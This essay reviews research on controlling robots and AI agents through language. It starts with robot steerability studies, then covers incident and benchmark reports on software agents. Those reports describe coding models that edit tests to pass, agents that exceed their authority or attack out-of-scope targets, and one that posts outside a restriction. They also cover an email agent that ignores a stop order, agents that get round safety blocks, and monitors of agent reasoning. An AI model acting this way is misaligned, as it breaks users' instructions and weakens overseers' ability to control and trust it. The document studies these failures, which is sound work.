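The overall scores include many tasks that a robot could guess from the scene, but they still imply a minimum success rate on the Goal suite, which supplies 410 of the 1,537 reworded tasks. Even if the *ΔWAM* model succeeded on every task in the other three suites, it must have completed about two-thirds of the Goal tasks to reach 91.2% overall. OpenVLA-OFT completed 53.2% of the Goal tasks a year earlier. For the model in *RoboSeed*, the minimum is only 40%. So language models have narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar wording but not closed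 it.

In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) found that instructions with similar meanings can produce very different behaviour. A robot told to "put the bowls away" might leave some out but succeed with another wording, and it is hard to predict which wording will work. They had a language model generate 16 variants of a sequence of instructions, tried them on the robot, and trained a second language model to produce the kind that worked best. This model rewrites the instruction as the robot acts. In familiar settings, it improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm, with no change to the robot's policy.

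The robot therefore already had skills that it didn't use when given the original wording. The method also predicts whether rewriting will help, and keeps the person's own instruction if the expected benefit is too small. The researchers added this safeguard because rewriting sometimes made the robot do worse in unfamiliar settings. When the system does rewrite an instruction, the robot receives wording that the person didn't write.

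## Does control by language carry over from simulation to robots?

Most experiments so far were run in games or simulators, where a failed run does no damage and the next can start immediately. Physical robots work under different conditions, and each difference could weaken particular components of control.

### What changes on a physical robot

Physical contact is difficult to simulate. A cup that lifts cleanly in simulation may slip, tip over or catch on the cup next to it in reality. This could narrow the range of instructions a robot can carry out, because it can only follow an instruction if the skills required still work on real objects.

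Sensor noise can make a robot's behavior depend less on the instruction. Glare or a knocked camera can make a robot confuse an orange cup with a red one. It will then fetch the wrong cup even though the instruction influenced its choice, and to the person watching, it seems to have ignored them.

Delay can make a robot harder to redirect and also harder to restrain, since a robot that stops a second late may already have hit something. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, notes that simulated tests often hide this problem by pausing the simulator while a model computes its next move. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) points out that people add delay too, because typing or speaking an instruction can take several seconds. Its robot starts moving once the first few words seem to identify the target, which cut the average time per task on a real arm from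 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. An instruction like "place any food except the chips on the plate" would be hard for this approach, because the robot might start moving before it received the exception.

A simulator can restore every object to the same position for each run of an instruction-swap test, but in a real room someone has to put the objects back by hand and can't place them exactly. Real-robot studies can usually manage only tens of runs per condition, according to Hickok, so it is harder to verify that a robot's behavior depends on the instruction. Redirecting a robot is also harder, because it has to begin the new instruction with the room in whatever state the old one left it.

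A real room also lacks an exact check of success. Hickok's simulator can verify that an object ended up within two inches of another and that the arm is no longer touching it. With a physical robot, a person or a learned judge has to decide whether the task succeeded. This puts persistence at risk, because further training against a faulty judge can change how the robot responds to an instruction.

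Finally, a robot's errors can injure people and break things, so restraint matters far more than in a game. Realistic images do little to reduce most of these differences, so SIMA 2's results in photorealistic generated worlds are weak evidence about robots.

The consequences of errors also help to explain why most robot policies learn by imitation. *BEE* (2026), a method for RL on real robots, is based on the premise that free exploration is impractical on them, so human corrections are indispensable during training. Most of the robot evidence therefore bears on language-conditioned policies in general and only partly on RL. An imitation-trained robot has no reward to lose by obeying, so testing it can't show whether a robot rewarded for speed would obey an order to slow down.

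### The same policy in simulation and on hardware

The ideal experiment would swap the instructions given to a policy in a simulator, repeat the swap with the same policy on the physical robot, and compare the results. No such study seems to have been published as of October 2026.

Hickok's study comes closest. It uses the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150, and a detailed simulation of the same arm and room. Five policies that had not been trained on real data from this set-up controlled both the real and simulated arms without retraining. The policies ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. But the simulation overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation might succeed only 49% to 71% of the time on the real arm.

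Some of the instructions, such as "Move the scissors right", ask for things that a robot couldn't infer from the scene alone, and the researcher added distracting objects of the same type or colour. A policy that ignored its instructions would do badly on these tasks. In others, the robot only has to put every object in a bin. The success rates don't distinguish a robot that misread the instruction from one that dropped the right object. The study therefore shows that rankings by task success can carry over to hardware, but not whether dependence on the instruction does.

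Simulators don't always err in the same direction. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation reconstructed from a real scene underestimated success on two tasks, although it ranked three types of policy correctly. Hickok also cites a study with 1,115 real runs in which a well-known simulator's rankings agreed only weakly with those from the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that developers have not widely adopted simulation benchmarks as reliable substitutes for real tests. A simulator checked against a particular robot can help a developer choose between policies, but a person working next to the robot also needs to know how often it will do what they ask.

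### Changing the instruction in the middle of a task

*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that fail to switch tasks when they get a new instruction partway through. For example, a robot on its way to close an oven is told "put the bowl in the sink" and closes the oven anyway, although it can do both tasks when asked separately. The paper treats steerability as a property of the state and the policy together, with the policy acting in closed loop, meaning that it keeps observing the results of its actions and choosing new ones. So the same robot may be easy to redirect before it grasps anything and impossible to redirect a second later.

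Let P_k(s) be the probability that the policy completes task k if it starts in state s with the instruction for k. The states from which it can do the task reliably are

S_k = {s : P_k(s) ≥ α},

where α is a chosen threshold, such as 0.8. A state is steerable between tasks i and j if a person can switch the instruction there in either direction and the policy still completes the new task with probability at least α. The *steerability coverage ratio* is

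SCR = (number of states steerable between i and j) ÷ |S_i ∪ S_j|.

The denominator counts the states from which the policy can do at least one of the tasks. If the policy responds only to its current observation and instruction, it makes no difference what it was doing before the switch, and the ratio becomes

SCR = |S_i ∩ S_j| ÷ |S_i ∪ S_j|.

In a made-up example, a robot can close the oven from seven positions and put the bowl in the sink from six, and three of those positions work for both tasks. The ratio of shared positions to all distinct positions is 3 ÷ (7 + 6 − 3) = 0.3. If the robot then learns to put the bowl in the sink from two more of the oven positions, the ratio rises to 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.

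The ratio depends on both the robot's responsiveness and its skill, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the robot ignored the new instruction. It may have turned towards the bowl at once but failed to pick it up from that angle.

Chen and colleagues measured steerability in LIBERO's Goal suite by letting the robot begin a task, changing the instruction at various points up to step 100, and recording whether it completed the new task. They tested every pair of tasks and repeated each switch ten times. This took about 18,000 runs, which would hardly be practical on a physical robot.

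| Model | Success on single tasks | Average success after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | over 90% | 25.2% |
| MolmoAct | over 90% | 29.5% |
| π0.5 | over 90% | 40.3% |

Switching usually worked early in a task and failed more often later. At the start, the shared scene of the Goal suite doesn't show which of the ten tasks the robot was given. If the tasks are equally common, the uncertainty H(ℓ | s) is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Once the robot is holding the wine bottle, its progress shows which task it was given, and the uncertainty falls towards zero. A policy can therefore learn to use the instruction at the beginning and rely on the image after that. Such a policy would pass an instruction-swap test at the start of a task but fail the same test halfway through.

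The researchers found some support for this explanation. They trained a simple classifier to predict the instruction from the model's internal representation of the camera images. When two runs began in the same scene with different instructions, the classifier could tell them apart only after the robot had touched something.

### Teaching a robot to change course

*ReSteer* adds the missing examples. A program divides recorded demonstrations into three stages: before the grasp, carrying and placing. It takes a position from one task, finds a nearby position at the same stage of another task, and connects the two with a straight movement. The robot then continues under the second task's instruction. Like the alternative drives in *Cartender*, these examples pair one scene with different instructions and actions, but the scene comes from the middle of a task.

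Creating these examples for every position would take too long, so the researchers looked for positions where the instruction had little effect on the robot's actions, as measured by I(a; ℓ | s) at each position. Across models and training methods, this measure correlated at 0.74 with success after a switch. It can identify only positions where redirection will fail, not those where it will succeed, because a policy may respond to each instruction with a different wrong action.

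In simulation, the researchers added a second stage in which the robot attempted many switches and they trained it on the successful ones. This is close to RL because the robot learns from its own attempts, selected by whether they succeeded. Together, the two stages raised success after a switch by 10 or 11 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). Starting from π0.5's 40.3%, the robot would still fail about half the time.

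The gains were much larger on a real robot arm in a small kitchen, where the researchers used only the first stage. The table gives success rates for π0.5 without extra training, after ordinary demonstrations of the four kitchen tasks, and after *ReSteer*.

| Switch | π0.5 | With demonstrations | With *ReSteer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close oven → bowl on shelf | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Bowl on shelf → close oven | 0% | 40% | 100% |
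| Tea bag in drawer → bowl on shelf | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Bowl on shelf → bowl in sink | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Close oven → tea bag in drawer | 0% | 60% | 60% |

The averages are 24%, 40% and 84%, but the paper's text gives 7%, 33% and 73% without explaining the difference. The rates in each row are all multiples of 20%, which would be consistent with five attempts per switch, so a single row is weak evidence. In the first row, for example, the untrained model always put the bowl on the shelf after a switch, although it succeeded in only 20% of attempts when that was its only task.

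The overall pattern is more reliable. Ordinary demonstrations raised success on single tasks to 90%, but the robot still failed most switches. Making a robot better at its tasks therefore doesn't necessarily make it easier to redirect. The tests also cover only part of redirection, because every new instruction was for another task from the training data, and none was to stop or to put something back.

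### Choosing words as a decision problem

Instead of retraining the VLA model, Jeong and colleagues, whose language model rewrites a person's instructions, treat the choice of words as a decision problem. At each step, a program observes the scene and the person's request and chooses a sentence as its action. The VLA model turns the sentence into a short series of movements, which change the scene, and the program chooses again. The program earns a reward of 1 if the robot completes the person's task and 0 otherwise.

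A sequence of sentences is worth using if its *language improvement* is positive:

Δ = (success rate with the new sentences) − (success rate when the original instruction is repeated).

If the robot sorts two cubes correctly in 12 of 20 runs with the original instruction and in 17 of 20 with a rewritten sequence, Δ is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

Nobody can calculate Δ from the meaning of the words, because the wording that works is often counter-intuitive. In one simulated setting, instructions from a general vision-language model that had no trial runs on the robot raised success from 51.2% to 53.1%. Instructions from a model trained to describe successful runs step by step raised it to 55.0%, but did worse than the original instruction in two of three unfamiliar settings. Success reached 63.9% only after the researchers tried many phrasings on the robot and trained the model on the best ones.

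The gains of 24.7% and 65.0% mentioned earlier are relative. Success rose from 51.2% to 63.8% in simulation and from 50% to 82.5% on the real arm. The simulated and real arms used different versions of π0.5 and had different tasks, so these figures don't show that language works better on hardware.

Part of the benefit came from changing the instruction as the scene changed. In one run, a person took a green cube that the robot had already put in the blue basket and returned it to the table. With the original instruction, the robot then put the cube in the orange basket. When the learned program instead detected the change and sent "Put the green block in the blue bin", the robot recovered. Writing the instructions slowed the system, which could update its plan 3.6 times a second, down from 14.7.

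### Behaviour that no phrasing reaches

Rewording instructions cannot help if they don't affect the model's behavior or if the model lacks the skill. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a robot is asked to pour from a cup but can only pick things up and put them down.

The tests also covered 13 new combinations of familiar behaviours. On one, putting soup and butter in a basket, rewording the instruction raised success from 36% to 88%. On seven others, including putting a wine bottle in a drawer and closing it, the robot never succeeded with the original instruction, with learned wording or after further training of the VLA model. This suggests that wording was not the only obstacle, though a different instruction might still work, because the program had not searched for phrasings on those tasks.

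Rewording can also do harm, and in one test on the real arm it reduced success from 66.7% to 46.7%. The safeguard described earlier lets the program intervene only when its predicted Δ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using cases where rewording was known to hurt. With 19 such cases and a target of 10%, the threshold would be the 18th-lowest prediction. The prediction for a new harmful case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 19, so it exceeds the threshold at most 2 times in 20.

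On the real arm, the share of harmful cases in which the program intervened fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those used to set the threshold. "Harm" here means only a lower success rate on the task, so a rewording that made the robot knock over a glass but still complete the task would count as harmless.

### When a program talks to the robot for the person

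A person might welcome a program that rewords their requests into instructions their robot can follow. They can phrase a request in their own way and don't have to learn by trial and error that "stash the butter" fails where "put the butter in the basket" works (an invented example). In this sense the program increases control, because the person can get the robot to do more of what it is capable of by asking.

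The program also takes over part of the person's choice of what to ask for. It learns which sentences make the task succeed, but the test for success may leave out things the person cares about. If someone asks for a cup to be put away gently and the test covers only where the cup ends up, the program could learn to drop "gently" whenever that makes passing the test more likely. The researchers limited this risk by searching among paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning.

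The sentences also become less useful for supervision, since a sentence chosen because it works on a particular robot may not describe what the robot will do. Developers can reduce these problems by showing the person both versions and letting them send their own words directly to the robot. An instruction-swap test should also cover what the person says to the program, as with SIMA 2's supervisor.

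Jeong and colleagues compared the program with an instruction that never changed. They didn't ask people to find better phrasings, so it is unknown whether the program beats a person who watches the robot fail and then rewords the instruction.

### Talking to a robot while it works

People had already guided a real robot this way in 2022, when Lynch, Wahid and colleagues trained an arm to push eight plastic blocks around a table (*Interactive Language*). Operators moved the arm by remote control for about 2,700 hours. Other people then watched the recordings, marked short stretches of behaviour and wrote a command for each. The arm learned by imitating nearly 300,000 of these examples. In tests of 20 randomly chosen commands, such as "nudge the yellow heart a bit right", it succeeded 93.5% of the time.

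As in SIMA 2's free-play recordings, the commands were added after the actions. But with eight blocks on the table, many pushes were possible at any moment, and the operators moved from one goal to another without resetting the scene, so one could seldom have predicted the next push from the picture alone.

Lynch and colleagues then had a person guide the arm towards larger goals, such as arranging blocks into a smiley face. In one condition the person could speak at any time, and in the other they had to choose all their commands beforehand.

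| How the person gave commands | Average number of commands | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in advance | 6.5 | 25% |
| Live | 15 | 85% |

The policy was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from letting the person respond as the task unfolded. Blocks slide unpredictably when the robot pushes them at a single point, and a person who sees one heading for the edge can say "move the block away from the edge". The 85% therefore measures the person and the robot together. The result is strong evidence that people can redirect a physical robot with language, though the movements were brief and low-risk.

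Many later robots accept a command but are not designed for this kind of exchange. *WCM* (2026) argues that following instructions is not the same as letting a person intervene or revise the goal during a task, and introduces nine real-world tasks that include live correction. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), an LLM writes the robot's program, revises it in response to a person's spoken-style corrections, and saves the result for later tasks. On a real robot arm, this system outperformed VLA models on long tasks such as folding cloth.

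*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of verbal correction most closely, although its corrections are not live. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". An LLM converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds a small push to the robot's actions during that window in later runs. The VLA model never receives the sentence, so the correction can work even if the model follows language poorly.

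These corrections only help when the robot has chosen the right object and plan but moves too far or not far enough. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, it picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions. It succeeded in all 30 when given one corrective sentence for each group of ten attempts that was going wrong. It failed all 30 attempts at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. In simulation, the robots moved too far or not far enough on only 22–23% of the instructions they failed. On about half, the robot misunderstood a phrase such as "the middle bowl", and pushing it in some direction doesn't show it which bowl the person meant.

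Kwon and colleagues suggest that the value of the correction comes from human judgement, because GPT-5 mini was shown the same failures and fixed none of them. They tried only one small model with simple prompts, so a better model might succeed. The researchers also wrote the human corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would do.

Reusing a correction without watching the robot can cause failures. On a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, they applied the same one-sentence correction to all 50 runs. It fixed five of the nine runs that had failed, but made eight of the 41 successful runs fail. Someone correcting the robot live would have had no reason to intervene in those 41.

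## Do agents that work on computers stay within their instructions?

Software agents are LLMs that operate programs to edit code, search the web, manage email and place orders at a person's request. Developers train them further by RL, often on tasks where success can be checked automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests. People direct them in ordinary language through products such as ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These agents are probably the most widely used RL-trained policies that take instructions in words.

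Training rewards agents that work on computers for finishing tasks, so researchers can also use them to test whether an agent obeys an instruction that gets in the way of finishing, which they can't test with imitation-trained robots.

### Four ways to overstep

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox and adds, "Don't delete anything until I approve it." If the agent deletes a message without approval, it has broken an *explicit instruction*. If it forwards private messages to a colleague for advice, it has crossed an *unstated limit*. Nobody mentioned forwarding, but most people would expect the agent to ask first.

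An explicit instruction can fail for different reasons. An LLM works from a limited amount of text, called its context, and during a long task the agent's software may have to shorten earlier text to make room. If this removes the rule about approval, the rule is a *lost instruction*. If the rule is still in the context, but training has given the agent such a strong tendency to complete tasks that it deletes the messages anyway, the rule is an *outweighed instruction*.

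The remedy depends on the cause. Repeating the rule before each deletion would help if the agent had lost the instruction, but might not if the agent had given something else more weight. If the user never stated the limit, a clearer request would help. Incident reports often describe only the deletion, so separating the causes requires an experiment.

### When passing the tests means breaking the instruction

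*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written requirement. For example, the correct answer to a problem might be 2 while the test accepted only 3. An agent could pass only by violating the requirement, so its pass rate is also its violation rate.

In one set of tasks, each requiring a single function, the researchers varied the wording of the instruction. Every version prohibited changing the tests.

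| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the requirement and pass all tests | over 85% | over 85% |
| Follow the requirement | over 85% | over 85% |
| Follow the requirement, and stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |

GPT-5's highest violation rate was 92%. The wording that increased control did not significantly change how well the models did on the ordinary versions of these tasks.

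The instruction in the first row contains two incompatible requests. The second row is more revealing because its instruction didn't include passing the tests, and the agents still passed them almost every time. We would expect this if training had taught them to treat passing as the goal. But Zhong and colleagues didn't compare the models with versions that had no RL training, so this explanation is an inference.

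Wording had less effect on longer tasks, which used several files from real software projects. Replacing a looser instruction with the strict one lowered GPT-5's violation rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. One reason may be that the agents had no practical way to obey. They were told to stop if a test was wrong, but the set-up made them continue for a fixed number of turns and showed them every failure. When the researchers let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

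The Claude models mostly violated the requirement by editing the tests, which the instruction forbade in capital letters. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests unchanged. In those cases, the models obeyed the ban on editing but still violated the requirement it was meant to protect. Making the test files read-only therefore worked well against Opus 4.1 but did not block the other methods.

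All these models date from 2025. The more capable ones generally had higher violation rates, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Sonnet 3.7.

### How often newer agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent models in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. An agent that posts the user's code on the forum has overstepped, even if it then finds the right fix.

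The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with every model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same agent program, so the choice of model can make a large difference. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

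Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious text (17.6%). They also overstepped slightly more often when the action caused no direct harm (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). An action that causes no direct harm, such as deleting an unimportant email without permission, is still a failure of control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what a person has authorised.

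A simulated user was available throughout but replied only when the agent asked something. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted this user before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. If the two groups cover all the runs, agents asked in only about a third of them. Asking may not have caused the lower rate, since a model careful enough to ask may also be careful in other ways.

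*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on limits that agents have to infer from professional norms and the rules of a simulated workplace. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email should use the contact record it was given and not search a manager's mailbox for more material. Each of the 648 tasks can be completed by a laborious method, but also has a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to take. The table shows five of the 13 models.

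| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a limit | Completed it within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 does better than Ministral on completed tasks but much worse on tasks completed within limits. Llama-4-Maverick rarely crossed a limit, mainly because it rarely got far enough to do so. In most violations, the agent collected more data than the task needed. For 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run succeeded without any violation.

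The percentages are high partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Their automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed a limit, and four of those eight runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the highest rate in the table. When people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and don't claim that it measures how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The 19.2% doesn't measure that either, because every task in that study is based on a case where an agent had already overstepped.

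### Writing the limit down

If an agent crosses a limit because nobody stated it, stating it should help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested this on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The agent worked on simulated security exercises so hard that earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). LLMs simulated everything the agent touched, so it attacked no real system.

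This is close to an instruction-swap test for a prohibition, and including the prohibition reduced violations from 12.0% to 0.4%. But the missing sentence does not fully explain the 60 runs, because in a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra's written reasoning always addressed what was in scope. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It also frequently considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

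OpenAI made a similar comparison in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software. It ran its models with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

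The policy more than halved unwanted outcomes for Sol, Astra's predecessor. Astra was already cautious without it because OpenAI had trained it to take care with consequential actions, so it depends less on written instructions for caution than Sol did. This training protects users who forget to state a limit, but OpenAI chose that default for them. Users who want a different limit still have to rely on the agent following what they write.

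### Has instruction following improved?

Astra also did better than Sol in other tests in the system card. In one, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a software warning, such as a denial of access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

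OpenAI also tested what agents do when they cannot solve their assigned problem. It took very hard security exercises and added an easier target that the agent had no authority to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI's announcement of the model gives 48%). Astra never did, even though it solved the real problem only 1.3% of the time and so had plenty of opportunity to gain by disobeying. This is some of the best evidence that training can weaken the tendency to put scoring well ahead of following instructions. But AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of its exercises, so a rate of zero on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

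Those tests were designed to provoke failures. To estimate what happens in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both models continue from the same point, with an LLM simulating the computer's responses. An automated monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). In one of these runs, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications and used a service's secret credentials to read workplace messages without asking for permission. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to treating anything that isn't clearly prohibited as allowed.

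The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct. This could explain some of the drop in flags. Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those runs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes awareness of testing a less likely explanation for this result, though models may notice a test without writing it down.

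### Instructions on long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff asked it to improve a method in a public competition for training small language models, and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The competition's instructions were to post results on a public website. After about an hour of trying, the model got past restrictions on outside access and posted its results there.

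This broke an explicit instruction, but OpenAI's account does not establish why. The model may have lost the staff's instruction during the long task, or it may have used the competition's rules to decide what counted as finishing the job. SIMA 2's test scores also did not show which instruction an agent follows when two conflict.

Earlier models seem to have made the same mistake about where to post the results, but it stayed hidden because they gave up on posting when they could not reach the website. An agent can become harder to control just by getting better at what it tries to do. Intervening afterwards also did only limited good. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

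OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained a model to remember them better and reports that this made the model follow them for longer, but gives no figures.

An incident from February 2026 may have been another case of a lost instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting messages, apparently because the software had shortened its context and dropped her instruction to wait, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She told it from her phone to stop, but it continued, so she ran to her computer to end it.

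The agent later told Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it. Her question had just mentioned the rule, so the agent's answer doesn't show that the rule was in its context when it deleted the emails. The agent's failure to stop is at least as serious as the deletions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 695 recorded cases, also describes incidents that ended only when somebody acted from outside the conversation.

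After its own incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. It can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier tasks and judged every action the monitor missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation of agents and its alignment training after a more serious incident that July, when its agents left a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

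### What a list of incidents cannot show

More incidents came to light in the autumn. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude agent working on an internal statistics project had got past a paywall, without being asked to, to obtain early-voting data from the US state of Georgia. The company said the agent had retrieved only aggregate counts and altered nothing. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* also describes a Claude model that was given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and sent a false tip about a homicide to a police website. Nobody seems to have told it which pages were off limits, so the limit it crossed was probably unstated. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic called this encouraging but said it needed more testing before drawing firm conclusions.

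Such reports prove that a failure is possible and can reveal how it happens, but they don't show how common it is. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. That count is hard to interpret without the number of runs without a breach. For example, at the rate of serious flags that OpenAI found for Astra, one in 1,600 tasks, 50 million tasks (an invented number) would produce about 31,000 flags.

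A few reports include the total number of runs or cases. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs (8.2%). That rate is for a single hard challenge. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 261 of the 695 cases involved an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. All 695 cases were recorded failures, so this share doesn't show how often a user should expect a failure.

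The incidents also don't show whether language makes agents more or less controllable than the alternatives, because every agent involved took instructions in words. A fair comparison would need a similarly capable agent that was given the same jobs through a coded goal or demonstrations, and none of these reports includes one. Some incidents might have been worse without the instruction, and others might not have happened if a programmer had specified the permitted actions.

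### A stronger agent that kept within limits less well

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also less accurate in telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify in its public comments. The press accounts give no rates, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been only slightly worse than the previous Astra and may still have been better than Sol.

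The decision shows that an improvement in instruction following can be lost in the next round of development, and that a developer's own tests can detect the loss in time to affect a release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but it could continue without asking for permission and turn to outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the model.

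Agents that ask more often would presumably overstep less, but people delegate tasks partly to avoid questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 276 complaints about agents taking consequential steps without confirmation and 81 about agents asking unnecessarily. People are probably more likely to report a deleted file than a tiresome question, so the difference in how often the two problems happen may be smaller. The study also counted 498 complaints about agents acting outside the task. Asking more often would prevent this only if the agent recognised that it was about to leave the task.
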